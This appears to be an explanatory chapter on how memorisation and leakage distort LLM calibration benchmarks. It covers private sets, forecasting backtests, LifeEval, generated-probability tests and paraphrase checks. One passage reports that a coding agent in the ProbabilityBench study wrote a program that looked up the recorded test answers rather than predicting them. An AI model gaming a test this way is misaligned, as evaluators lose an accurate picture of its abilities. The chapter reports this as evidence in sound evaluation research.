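Keeping a test secret protects it from the most common way tests enter training data, which is a web crawl picking up a published copy. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) argues that private sets work but make independent verification harder, because outsiders must trust whoever holds the questions. Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation.

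Running a test can expose its questions to the model's developer. If only the developer hosts the model, the tester must send every question to the developer's servers. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but could store the questions and have experts or another model answer them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester usually cannot check whether the developer complies. A trusted intermediary can keep the answers and the marking away from the developer, but the model still has to receive the questions.

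Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that people copy new benchmarks into repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and that these copies can enter later training runs even when a developer excludes the original. A model can also pick up test questions through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the output of another model that has already seen them. Publishing a new set of questions at regular intervals limits the effect of these leaks, but it takes continual work and makes it difficult to compare models over time.

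Comparing a model's calibration on public and private questions could show how much contamination affects it. Scale Labs says that its private questions match the public ones in quality and difficulty, and that it periodically uses them to measure overfitting. However, it does not report model scores on them. If a model had a calibration error of 30% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

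Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. They start with a plain-text dataset $\mathcal{D}$, a transformation $\phi$ and a model $\mathcal{M}$ with parameters θ. The transformed dataset $\phi(\mathcal{D})$ is contamination-resistant if it meets two conditions:

- The output $\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D}))$ gives a valid measure of performance on the task.
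- Training steps on the transformed data, which follow the gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_{\theta},\phi(\mathcal{D}))$ of a loss $\mathcal{L}$, fail to improve the model's general performance.

They add three properties for practical use. Irreversibility means that recovering the plain text is too difficult or resource-intensive to be worthwhile. Equivalence means that the model gives approximately the same output as it would for the original questions, $\mathcal{M}(\phi(\mathcal{D})) \approx \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{D})$. Interoperability means that a tester can convert the dataset for use with a different model.

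Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing each question as vectors instead of text. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and software caches them so that later tokens can use them without recomputing them. The published file for each question would contain this cache, the last token's activations in the next-to-last layer, and the correct answer in plain text. A model can continue from the cache as if it had just read the question, but ordinary training needs the question's tokens. Testers would prepare the cache with one widely used "anchor" model and translate it mathematically for other models.

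This format looks difficult to make irreversible. In a standard model, the first layer's value vector for a token depends only on that token and, at most, its position. Anyone with the anchor model's weights could therefore compute the vector for every token in the vocabulary and recover the question word by word by looking up the matches. To prevent this, the format would need to hide or alter at least the first layer.

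Approximate equivalence is also a weaker guarantee for calibration than for accuracy. If the translation lowers the probability of the chosen option from 0.9 to 0.8 on every question, the model still chooses the same options, so its accuracy does not change, but its measured overconfidence falls by 10 percentage points. A tester would have to compare the model's confidence as well as its answers on some questions in both forms.

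### Questions about the future

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so the model cannot have memorised the outcome of a later event. For example, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models in April 2025, so their training text could have described the likely candidates, but not the parliamentary vote that confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko.

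The cleanest method is to record a model's forecasts now and score them once the events are over. That can take months, by which time developers may have replaced the model. Most researchers therefore use backtesting, which tests a model on events that have already happened but came after its training cutoff. These questions expire for newer models trained on later text, so the test needs a steady supply of new events. The time between a model's training cutoff and its release is also getting shorter, which leaves fewer events to use at release, when many researchers first test it.

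Backtesting also lets answers leak in ways that do not depend on ordinary memorisation. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examine several of them in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

A developer's stated cutoff does not guarantee that a model has no information about later events. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They caution that the model might have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit. A model may also get information about later events from user feedback data collected after the main training, or from the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. The release date is a safer limit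 for what the parameters contain, but using it leaves fewer past events for test questions.

Search tools can leak answers too. Forecasting systems usually search the web for evidence, so a tester who replays a question from March must hide everything published after March. Search engines' date filters can miss later information because pages are updated without getting a new date. One search result dated January 2024 mentioned that Nihon Hidankyo had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which wasn't announced until that October. A share-price page can keep an old address and date while its table includes yesterday's prices.

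Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, measured how much difference such pages make. They gave five models web tools and 61 past forecasting questions, first with the open web and then with a language model removing any result that revealed the outcome or carried a later date. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, fell from 69 to 35. The filter has the right answer, so some of the drop may come from it removing legitimate early articles that point towards that answer. Even so, a drop of that size in every model suggests that unfiltered backtests mostly measure how well models search.

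A third leak comes from search rankings, because search engines rank even old pages with models trained on recent data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, although it became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Date filters cannot fix this, so a tester would have to use an older ranking model or simple word matching, both of which may find less useful evidence.

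The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have an answer in 2025 only if she had already died. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred in a similar way. Questions written from news reports have a related bias because reporters write about things that happen. A small classifier from 2021, trained on questions of this kind and given no evidence, reached up to 80% accuracy on one set of four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%.

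These leaks affect a calibration test in much the same way as memorisation. A model that finds the outcome on a later web page can answer correctly with high confidence, and such answers dilute its errors on genuine forecasts. A low calibration error in a backtest is convincing only if the tester has also measured the leakage.

### An audit of leakage

Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *LEAF*, a regularly updated forecasting test that covers political and economic events, share prices, commodities, electricity and weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro searches for news relevant to each forecast. Two separate checkers, one using Gemini 3.1 Pro again and the other Claude 4.6 Sonnet, then examine each item. The system keeps an item only if both checkers judge it authentic and agree on when it became public.

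Forty-seven specialists, with an average of 13.6 years of professional experience, reviewed 500 cases, 100 from each area. Without the two checkers, 43 cases (8.6%) contained information from after the forecast date. With them, 8 did (1.6%), and in 5 of those the information was from only one day after that date. The share of cases with the correct publication date rose from 61% to 81%.

The remaining 1.6% is small if it refers to forecasting tasks, but the paper describes the 500 cases both as tasks and as news events. If it refers to events, the effect on forecasts could be much larger, because a model reads many events for each forecast. If a model reads 20 events, each with an independent 1.6% chance of leakage, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.984²⁰, or about 28%. Nearly a fifth of the publication dates were still wrong too, although a wrong date doesn't always reveal an outcome.

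Tan and colleagues also tested models on share-price trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training cutoffs. Performance was on average 147% higher, in relative terms, than on new data. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, though some of the gap may reflect differences in how predictable the markets were in the two periods.

### Calibration on a held-out forecasting test

Chandak and colleagues used forecasting questions to train and test calibration. Their training set, OpenForesight, has about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles. To avoid the problems of web search, they used fixed monthly news archives and gave the forecasting model only articles published at least a month before the event.

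For the final test, the researchers generated 1,000 questions from five news outlets not used for training. They removed questions that another model could not answer with a search tool, questions about events before the test period, and questions that failed a manual check. The remaining 302 questions cover May to August 2025. The test cost about $800 to create, or $2.65 per question, compared with $200 in prize money per question for the final Humanity's Last Exam.

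The model gives a short answer y and a probability q that it is right. Chandak and colleagues score it with a variant of the Brier score in which higher is better:

$$S' = \begin{cases} 1-(q-1)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The average of this score equals accuracy minus the usual Brier score, so their results can be converted to Brier scores. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 of the news questions and tested it on a separate validation set of 207 questions. Accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and S′ rose from −0.009 to 0.086.

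| | Accuracy | Usual Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.156 |
| After training | 0.224 | 0.138 | 0.174 |

Before training, the model scored worse on this measure than it would have by giving every answer the same confidence of 19.3%. After training, it scored better than that baseline. The final model, OpenForecaster8B, was also better calibrated than the original on the 302 held-out questions, and its S′ was higher than that of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

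Rewarding accuracy alone during training led to poor calibration. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded S′ alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost no confidence. Near-zero confidence in a wrong answer is almost perfectly calibrated, but such answers are useless as forecasts. Adding a separate reward for accuracy reduced the share of these answers to about 4%.

The training also improved calibration on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The model had no search results for these. This is evidence that calibration on forecasts and calibration on ordinary questions have something in common, though it may only be a general habit of overconfidence. A model that is overconfident everywhere will improve on every benchmark if training teaches it to report lower confidence.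 A higher AUROC on these benchmarks would be better evidence that the model had learned to recognise which of its answers are wrong.

### Do forecasts and answers test the same ability?

A forecasting test, unlike a question-answering test, mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the events themselves. The score does not show how much of each was present. If a model gives a football team a 60% chance of winning and the team loses, the forecast may still have been as good as anyone could make.

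Retrieved news articles raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tested. With those articles in the prompt, a model's confidence depends partly on how well it weighs documents, not just on whether it recognises the limits of its own knowledge. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting methods using the same dated evidence for each, so that differences in search could not affect the result. To test a model's awareness of its own knowledge, the tester could leave the evidence out.

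Base rates can make an uninformative forecaster look well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and one question for each: will this man become pope? One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. Treating the probability of "yes" as the confidence gives these scores:

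| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the other 95 | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.98 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has no information about the candidates. The second has a worse ECE, although its forecasts are far more useful and have a better Brier score. Forecasting tests are especially prone to this problem because many of their questions are about rare events.

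Linked events cause a larger statistical problem. Many political and economic outcomes in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A calibrated forecaster in September 2024 would have averaged over both possible winners, and so would have been wrong in the same direction on many questions. It would have looked worse than a forecaster who simply assumed the right winner.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Every visible coin has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. Before anyone knows the hidden result, the correct forecast for each visible coin is 1/2. But after many visible tosses, the share of heads will be close to either 2/3 or 1/3, so a forecaster who correctly said 1/2 will appear miscalibrated by about 17 percentage points. Someone who always forecasts 2/3 will look perfectly calibrated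 half the time and be off by about 33 points the other half.

More questions of the same kind do not solve this. The correlation between any two visible tosses is 1/9, and the effective number of independent questions among n is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)/9}$$

In this example, 300 tosses give only as much information as about 8.8 independent ones, and adding more tosses never raises that number above 9. The usual standard error, which assumes independence, would be 2.9 percentage points for 300 tosses, but the true one is about 17. Real questions are usually less closely linked than these coins, but a set of 302 from four months of news probably provides fewer than 302 independent tests. Paleka and colleagues recommend drawing questions from several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a single election or crisis affects only one of them.

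## Can a test use questions whose true probabilities are known?

A forecast of a news event is hard to grade because nobody knows what probability the best possible forecaster would have given. For some other questions, the test builder can calculate the chance that an answer is right and compare the model's confidence with that chance instead of with a single outcome.

This removes a lot of noise. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c, its expected Brier score is

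$$E[(c-y)^2] = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

where (c − p)² is the model's error and p(1 − p) comes from chance. With p = 0.75 and c = 0.9, the model's error contributes 0.0225 and chance contributes 0.1875. A tester who saw only outcomes would need about 470 such answers to measure the accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A tester who knows p can see the 15-point gap from one answer.

Such questions also limit how far memorisation can raise a model's accuracy. A model can memorise the capital of Kazakhstan, but not the age at which an unspecified American will die, though it may still have memorised the probabilities.

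### How LifeEval works

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval on this idea. Each question gives a sex, a minimum age and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. One question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years and sets a radius of 5. The model reasons briefly, guesses his age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from life tables published by the US Social Security Administration.

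Let a be the minimum age, s the sex, k the model's guess and r the radius. The life table gives $q_i(s)$, the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that the guess is right is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone aged a lives to age i. Here is a toy table for a person who has reached 80 and cannot live past 84:

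| Age | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching this age, S | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Death rate at this age, q | 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.429 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Chance of dying at this age, S × q | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A guess of 82 with a radius of 1 covers ages 81 to 83, so it is right with probability 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.75. A model that states 90% confidence in that guess is overconfident by 15 points. A guess of 81 is right with probability 0.60, but a model that makes this worse guess and states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

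No guess does better than 0.75 here, so Michael and colleagues would call 0.75 the question's maximum achievable score and 0.25 its difficulty. With a radius of 2, a guess of 82 covers every age and the difficulty falls to zero. The builder can vary the difficulty by changing the radius while keeping the same kind of question.

The probabilities are only as accurate as the life tables. These are period tables, which apply 2022 death rates to a whole lifetime. If a model's predictions allowed for improvements in medicine, it would give a 25-year-old a later age at death, which would lower its LifeEval score.

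### Results from eleven models

LifeEval was one of six question sets in a preregistered study, in which the researchers committed to an analysis plan beforehand. For LifeEval, they had planned to mark each guess as either inside or outside the correct range, but later used the actuarial probability instead.

The study covered five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1). All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models now exist. The table shows the published results averaged over all eleven.

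| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 |
| LifeEval | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 |

Weighted by the number of questions, these figures average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. The paper's headline figures are higher, at 88% and 79%, but the gap is also 9 points. HaluEval differs from the other sets because the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false, so its accuracy is just the share of those answers that were true.

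The logic puzzles show the hard-easy effect most clearly, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models solved about 96% of them and were underconfident by 2 points on average. The other seven solved 37% but stated 78% confidence, so they were overconfident by 41 points. The effect also appears in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), where all twelve models were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. Their overconfidence averaged about 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones.

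On LifeEval, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% at the smallest radius, where the true chance averaged 9.6%. At a radius of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The mean ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models.

| Model | Mean true chance of being right (%) | ECE | Hard-easy slope | Strong signs of table knowledge (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
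| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 71.0 |
| o3 | 54.2 | 0.029 | 0.19 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5 | 0.040 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8 | 0.098 | 0.19 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3 | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 0.142 | 0.94 | 9.9 |
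| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 0.185 | 0.87 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 0.267 | 1.00 | 0.0 |

All but one of the models had almost the same accuracy, close to the ceiling of 56.8%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the differences in ECE. LifeEval therefore compares models more fairly than most benchmarks do.

The slope measures how much overconfidence rises as a question's difficulty rises. Because most models' guesses are nearly optimal, a slope of 0 means confidence falls about as fast as the true chance, and a slope of 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 gave about 80% confidence whether it had to guess within 1 year or within 20.

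ECE can miss this failure. Haiku would have had an ECE of zero if it had given a confidence of 53% on every question. Because the true chance is known for each question, a tester could instead measure the size of the gap between confidence and true chance on each one and average those gaps, so errors in opposite directions would not cancel within a bin.

### Had the models memorised the life tables?

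The life tables are public, so Michael and colleagues checked the responses for signs of memorisation. A keyword search flagged 6,244 of the 8,261 responses, but many of these mentioned life expectancy only in general terms. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the responses by evidence of table knowledge. It classified 4,188 as showing no evidence, 2,225 as showing weak evidence, and 1,846 as showing strong evidence, meaning clear use of specific actuarial values.

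Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect persisted in the 4,188 responses, but only 116 of these came from the three best-calibrated models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so this is weak evidence about those models. Only three questions had a "no evidence" verdict for all five reasoning models. The judge was also one of the models under test, so it assessed its own reasoning.

Written reasoning cannot prove that a model had not memorised the tables, because even a vague remark such as "most men live to about 78" may draw on them. The prompt asked for concise reasoning, so the judge has little to inspect. Models that explain themselves more fully give the judge more chances to find signs of memorisation.

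Comparing the models is more informative. One of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses showed strong signs of table knowledge, compared with 537 of DeepSeek-R1's, yet the two models had similar ECE. A model can therefore be well calibrated on LifeEval without openly using the tables, though Sonnet may have used remembered values without writing them down.

### Generated questions

A test builder can avoid public tables by generating new questions from a known random process. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, filled templates with new numbers. In one question, a boy reaches into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must supply the colour he draws. GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%, although the true chance was about 50%.

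The researchers tested twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier, and measured the distance between each model's probabilities and the true ones. On the marble questions, GPT-4o's distance was 0.40, where 0 is perfect. Always giving 70% to the more common colour scored 0.15. Some models also gave a colour more probability because of its name or its position in the sentence. The researchers prompted the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers, but choosing the next word is a different task from stating a chance. A model that puts nearly all its probability on "red" might give the right fraction if asked.

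Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found that format had a similar effect on Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities instead of writing text. On 365 items whose text stated or implied the probability, Jev was off by an average of 8 points when it rated a proposition and 24 points when it chose between "True" and "False".

A more elaborate approach is to invent a small world and hide part of it. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, wrote programs that generate memos about paper submissions, company debts and possible information leaks. In the leak world, an AI worker gives each report a 16-letter identifier. Half the time it replaces the letter at one position with a secret letter. Suppose the memo says only that the secret letter lies between a and h, and the letter at that position is in this range. That always happens when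 the worker has leaked the letter, and happens in 8 cases out of 26 when it has not. The chance of a leak is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+8/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.765$$

The memo gives neither this figure nor the position. The model has to work out the pattern from example memos with known outcomes. Dai and colleagues then score its probability q against the true probability p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where lower is better:

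$$KL = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With p = 0.765, an answer of 0.70 scores 0.011 and an answer of 0.95 scores 0.198.

They tested eight decision models and eight text-generating ones, including much newer models than those in the LifeEval study. With 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on paper submissions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. On paper submissions, the divergence of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. The published entropy figures imply that predicting the base rate of acceptance, 24.1%, for every paper would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with 50 examples. Like the Brier score, the divergence penalises a model for failing to distinguish strong papers from weak ones, as well as for poor calibration.

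Known probabilities can also expose memorised answers. Dai and colleagues gave a coding agent the test outcomes and asked it to write a program that predicted them. In one credit-risk test, the program looked up the answers and matched all 500 recorded outcomes, although the best expected accuracy without the answers was 97.5%. The researchers then scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, so that predicting "default" for a company with a 12% chance of default scored 0.12. The program's accuracy fell to 96.1% because it had copied the unlikely outcomes along with the likely ones.

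### Known odds and missing knowledge

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may estimate probabilities well and still fail to detect gaps or errors in its own knowledge. To answer a LifeEval question, for example, it only has to estimate how much lifespans vary. Dai and colleagues make the related point that a question whose text states the relevant probabilities tests probabilistic reasoning rather than the model's own uncertainty.

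Michael and colleagues' results support the objection. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval but 0.39 on the logic puzzles, where it stated 81% confidence and solved 42%. The o3 model had an ECE of 0.03 on LifeEval and 0.22 on reading comprehension, where it was badly underconfident. Across the eleven models, ECE on LifeEval and ECE on BoolQ have a correlation of only about 0.3, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models.

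Recent models can also calculate probabilities almost perfectly when the problem is simple. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a list of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. When the cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors with reasoning turned on. A test made of such problems would be saturated, even if every question used new numbers. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five.

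Some of those errors may reflect how Sun and colleagues defined the "true" probabilities rather than poor reasoning. The outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt left this out. When they recalculated the probabilities assuming that it mattered which features were present, the models' measured errors shrank. A generated question has one correct probability only if the model has enough information to identify the rule that determines the outcome.

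Evidence on models' awareness of their own limits is less encouraging. On a graduate economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but for the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. *OpenEstimate* (2025) comes closer to testing both abilities, because models must use what they learned in training to state a probability distribution for a real-world quantity. The estimates of six leading models were about as informative as five samples from the underlying data.

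## Does rewording a memorised question make it a new test?

Questions with known odds reveal little about gaps in a model's knowledge, so a tester still needs ordinary questions. Many good ones are already on the web, so the model may have memorised them. One easy remedy is to reword the questions in an existing benchmark, in the hope that the model has memorised only the original wording. A reworded question is still fully answerable, unlike one with words deleted or masked, so a model that has learned the answer should be just as confident.

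### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is a paraphrase, such as replacing "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" with "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The answer is the same, so a well-calibrated model should be as confident as before. Rewording may cause a model that has memorised the exact wording to answer incorrectly, lose confidence or both, but it may have no effect on a model that has memorised the fact.

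On a multiple-choice test, the tester can reorder the options, which again should not change the model's confidence. Suppose a model has memorised only that the answer to a question is C. A random shuffle of four options leaves the right answer at C a quarter of the time. If the model keeps choosing C with 100% confidence, its accuracy on such questions falls to 25% and it is overconfident by 75 percentage points. If it has instead memorised the text of the right option, the shuffle makes no difference. Changing the order and the wording together would make their effects hard to separate, so *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the options in order while generating five paraphrases each for almost 54,000 questions.

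Adding wrong options is different, because it can make a question harder. A model that knows the answer should stay confident, but one that is guessing should drop from 25% confidence with four options to 10% with ten. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) varied the number of options in a set of factual questions and found that measured calibration improved as options were added, levelling off at 15 to 20 options for masked models and larger text-generating models. When two question sets had a similar number of options, the relationship between accuracy and calibration error was nearly the same on both. Calibration scores from a four-option test and a ten-option test are therefore not directly comparable.

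The tester can also change the format, for example by turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that supplying answer options significantly improved calibration in larger models, while smaller models still estimated their uncertainty poorly. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, presents each example in 35 prompt formats. Its designers expect memorisation to be tied to the exact phrasing, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model that had memorised one format would score only about 3% on that example.

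Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem changes the answer. A model that has memorised "36" as the answer to 12 × 3 will be confidently wrong when the problem becomes 14 × 3. A model that can multiply should be about as accurate and as confident as before, provided the new numbers are no harder. Similarly, Wei and colleagues reported that the Hubble models did poorly on near-copies of WinoGrande sentences they had memorised, where each near-copy has the opposite answer. Most factual questions have no numbers to change, so this remedy doesn't work for them.

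### How much does wording matter?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of paraphrases on 13 models, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove those whose meaning had changed. They also turned off random sampling, so that a model's answers would differ only because of the wording.

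Rewording typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 9.1% to 7.1%, but on 21.8% of the questions, its most common result across all wordings (right, wrong or no attempt) differed from its result on the original. If a model answers a question correctly in three wordings out of five, 100% confidence is too high for the question as a whole, even if the tester happens to use a wording the model answers correctly.

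On GSM8K, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average when the questions were reworded. Memorised wording could explain this, but so could faulty paraphrases. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that 92 to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the dataset, so changes in meaning could account for a drop of a few points. Very different models also had similar losses. GPT-4.1 fell 4.3 points from 94.0%, and the smallest Qwen 3 model fell 4.4 points from 62.7%.

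A paraphrase can also keep the meaning but make the question harder. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage. Their scores fell because paraphrasing the deliberately misleading endings had made the choice harder. If their confidence had stayed the same, they would have appeared about 21 points more overconfident without having memorised anything. This is why the rewording check described earlier subtracts a clean model's gap.

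### Overfitting to wording

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat sensitivity to wording as a form of overfitting, in which the model has linked answers to particular strings of words rather than to their meaning. They took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. For each question, they drew six answers from GPT-3.5, either all to one wording or one to each of six paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by the spread of the answers.

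When there are several answers to each wording, the spread has two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

The first part is the average variance among answers to the same wording. The second is the variance between the average answers to different wordings. Suppose a model answers the question about Balfour three times in each of two wordings. It answers "Campbell-Bannerman" all three times in the first wording, and "Asquith" twice and "Campbell-Bannerman" once in the second. If we code Campbell-Bannerman as 0 and Asquith as 1, the variances within the two wordings are 0 and 2/9, which average 1/9. The average answers are 0 and 2/3, and the variance between them is also 1/9. Cox and colleagues do the same calculation with vectors that represent the meaning of each answer, and add up the variance over all the dimensions.

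Their sensitivity ratio is the share of the total that comes from differences between wordings:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}}+\epsilon}{U_{\text{total}}+2\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε avoids division by zero. In the example, the ratio is almost exactly 0.5. Even a model that ignored wording would not score zero, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. With n answers per wording, its ratio would be about 1/n, which is 0.33 in this example.

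Cox and colleagues call the variance in answers between wordings epistemic and the variance in answers to the same wording aleatoric. These labels do not match their usual meanings, because a model that doesn't know a fact can also give varying answers to a single wording.

The table shows how well the total spread separated right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-3.5 figures use 6 answers per question and the Llama 2 figures use 12.

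| Model | Question set | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.790 | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| Llama 2 base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Llama 2 chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers from six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers from one wording, which scored 0.835. Cox and colleagues call these results "calibration", but they show only discrimination. The spread of the answers isn't a probability that a tester could check against accuracy.

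The Llama results are also evidence against memorised test questions as the cause. The chat model is the base model with further training, so both were pretrained on the same text. If the models had memorised the wording of the questions during pretraining, new wordings should have helped the base model too, but they hardly did. Cox and colleagues suggest that the later training caused the overfitting.

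Their sensitivity ratios support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. With two wordings and six answers each, the ratio on TriviaQA was 0.340 for the base model and 0.380 for the chat model, compared with 0.167 for a model that ignores wording. But when all the answers to a question are identical, both variances are zero and the formula gives 0.5. If the published ratios are averages over questions, a model that repeats the same answer more often would look more sensitive to wording, and chat models tend to give less varied answers.

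### Does confidence stay stable?

Xia and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence varies with the wording of the instruction. They kept each question fixed and used ten instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across the instructions that produced the same answer. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

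Robustness was between 0.89 and 0.99 on SciQ and PopQA, two sets of factual questions, so confidence usually varied by only a few points. But stability is a poor guide to calibration. On PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.61. The least stable method, a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its answer, had a robustness of 0.92 but an ECE of 0.14 and the highest AUROC of the ten methods. A method that always gives the same number would have perfect robustness. The robustness score also leaves out cases in which a new instruction changed the answer. Xia and colleagues did not test confidence based on agreement among samples.

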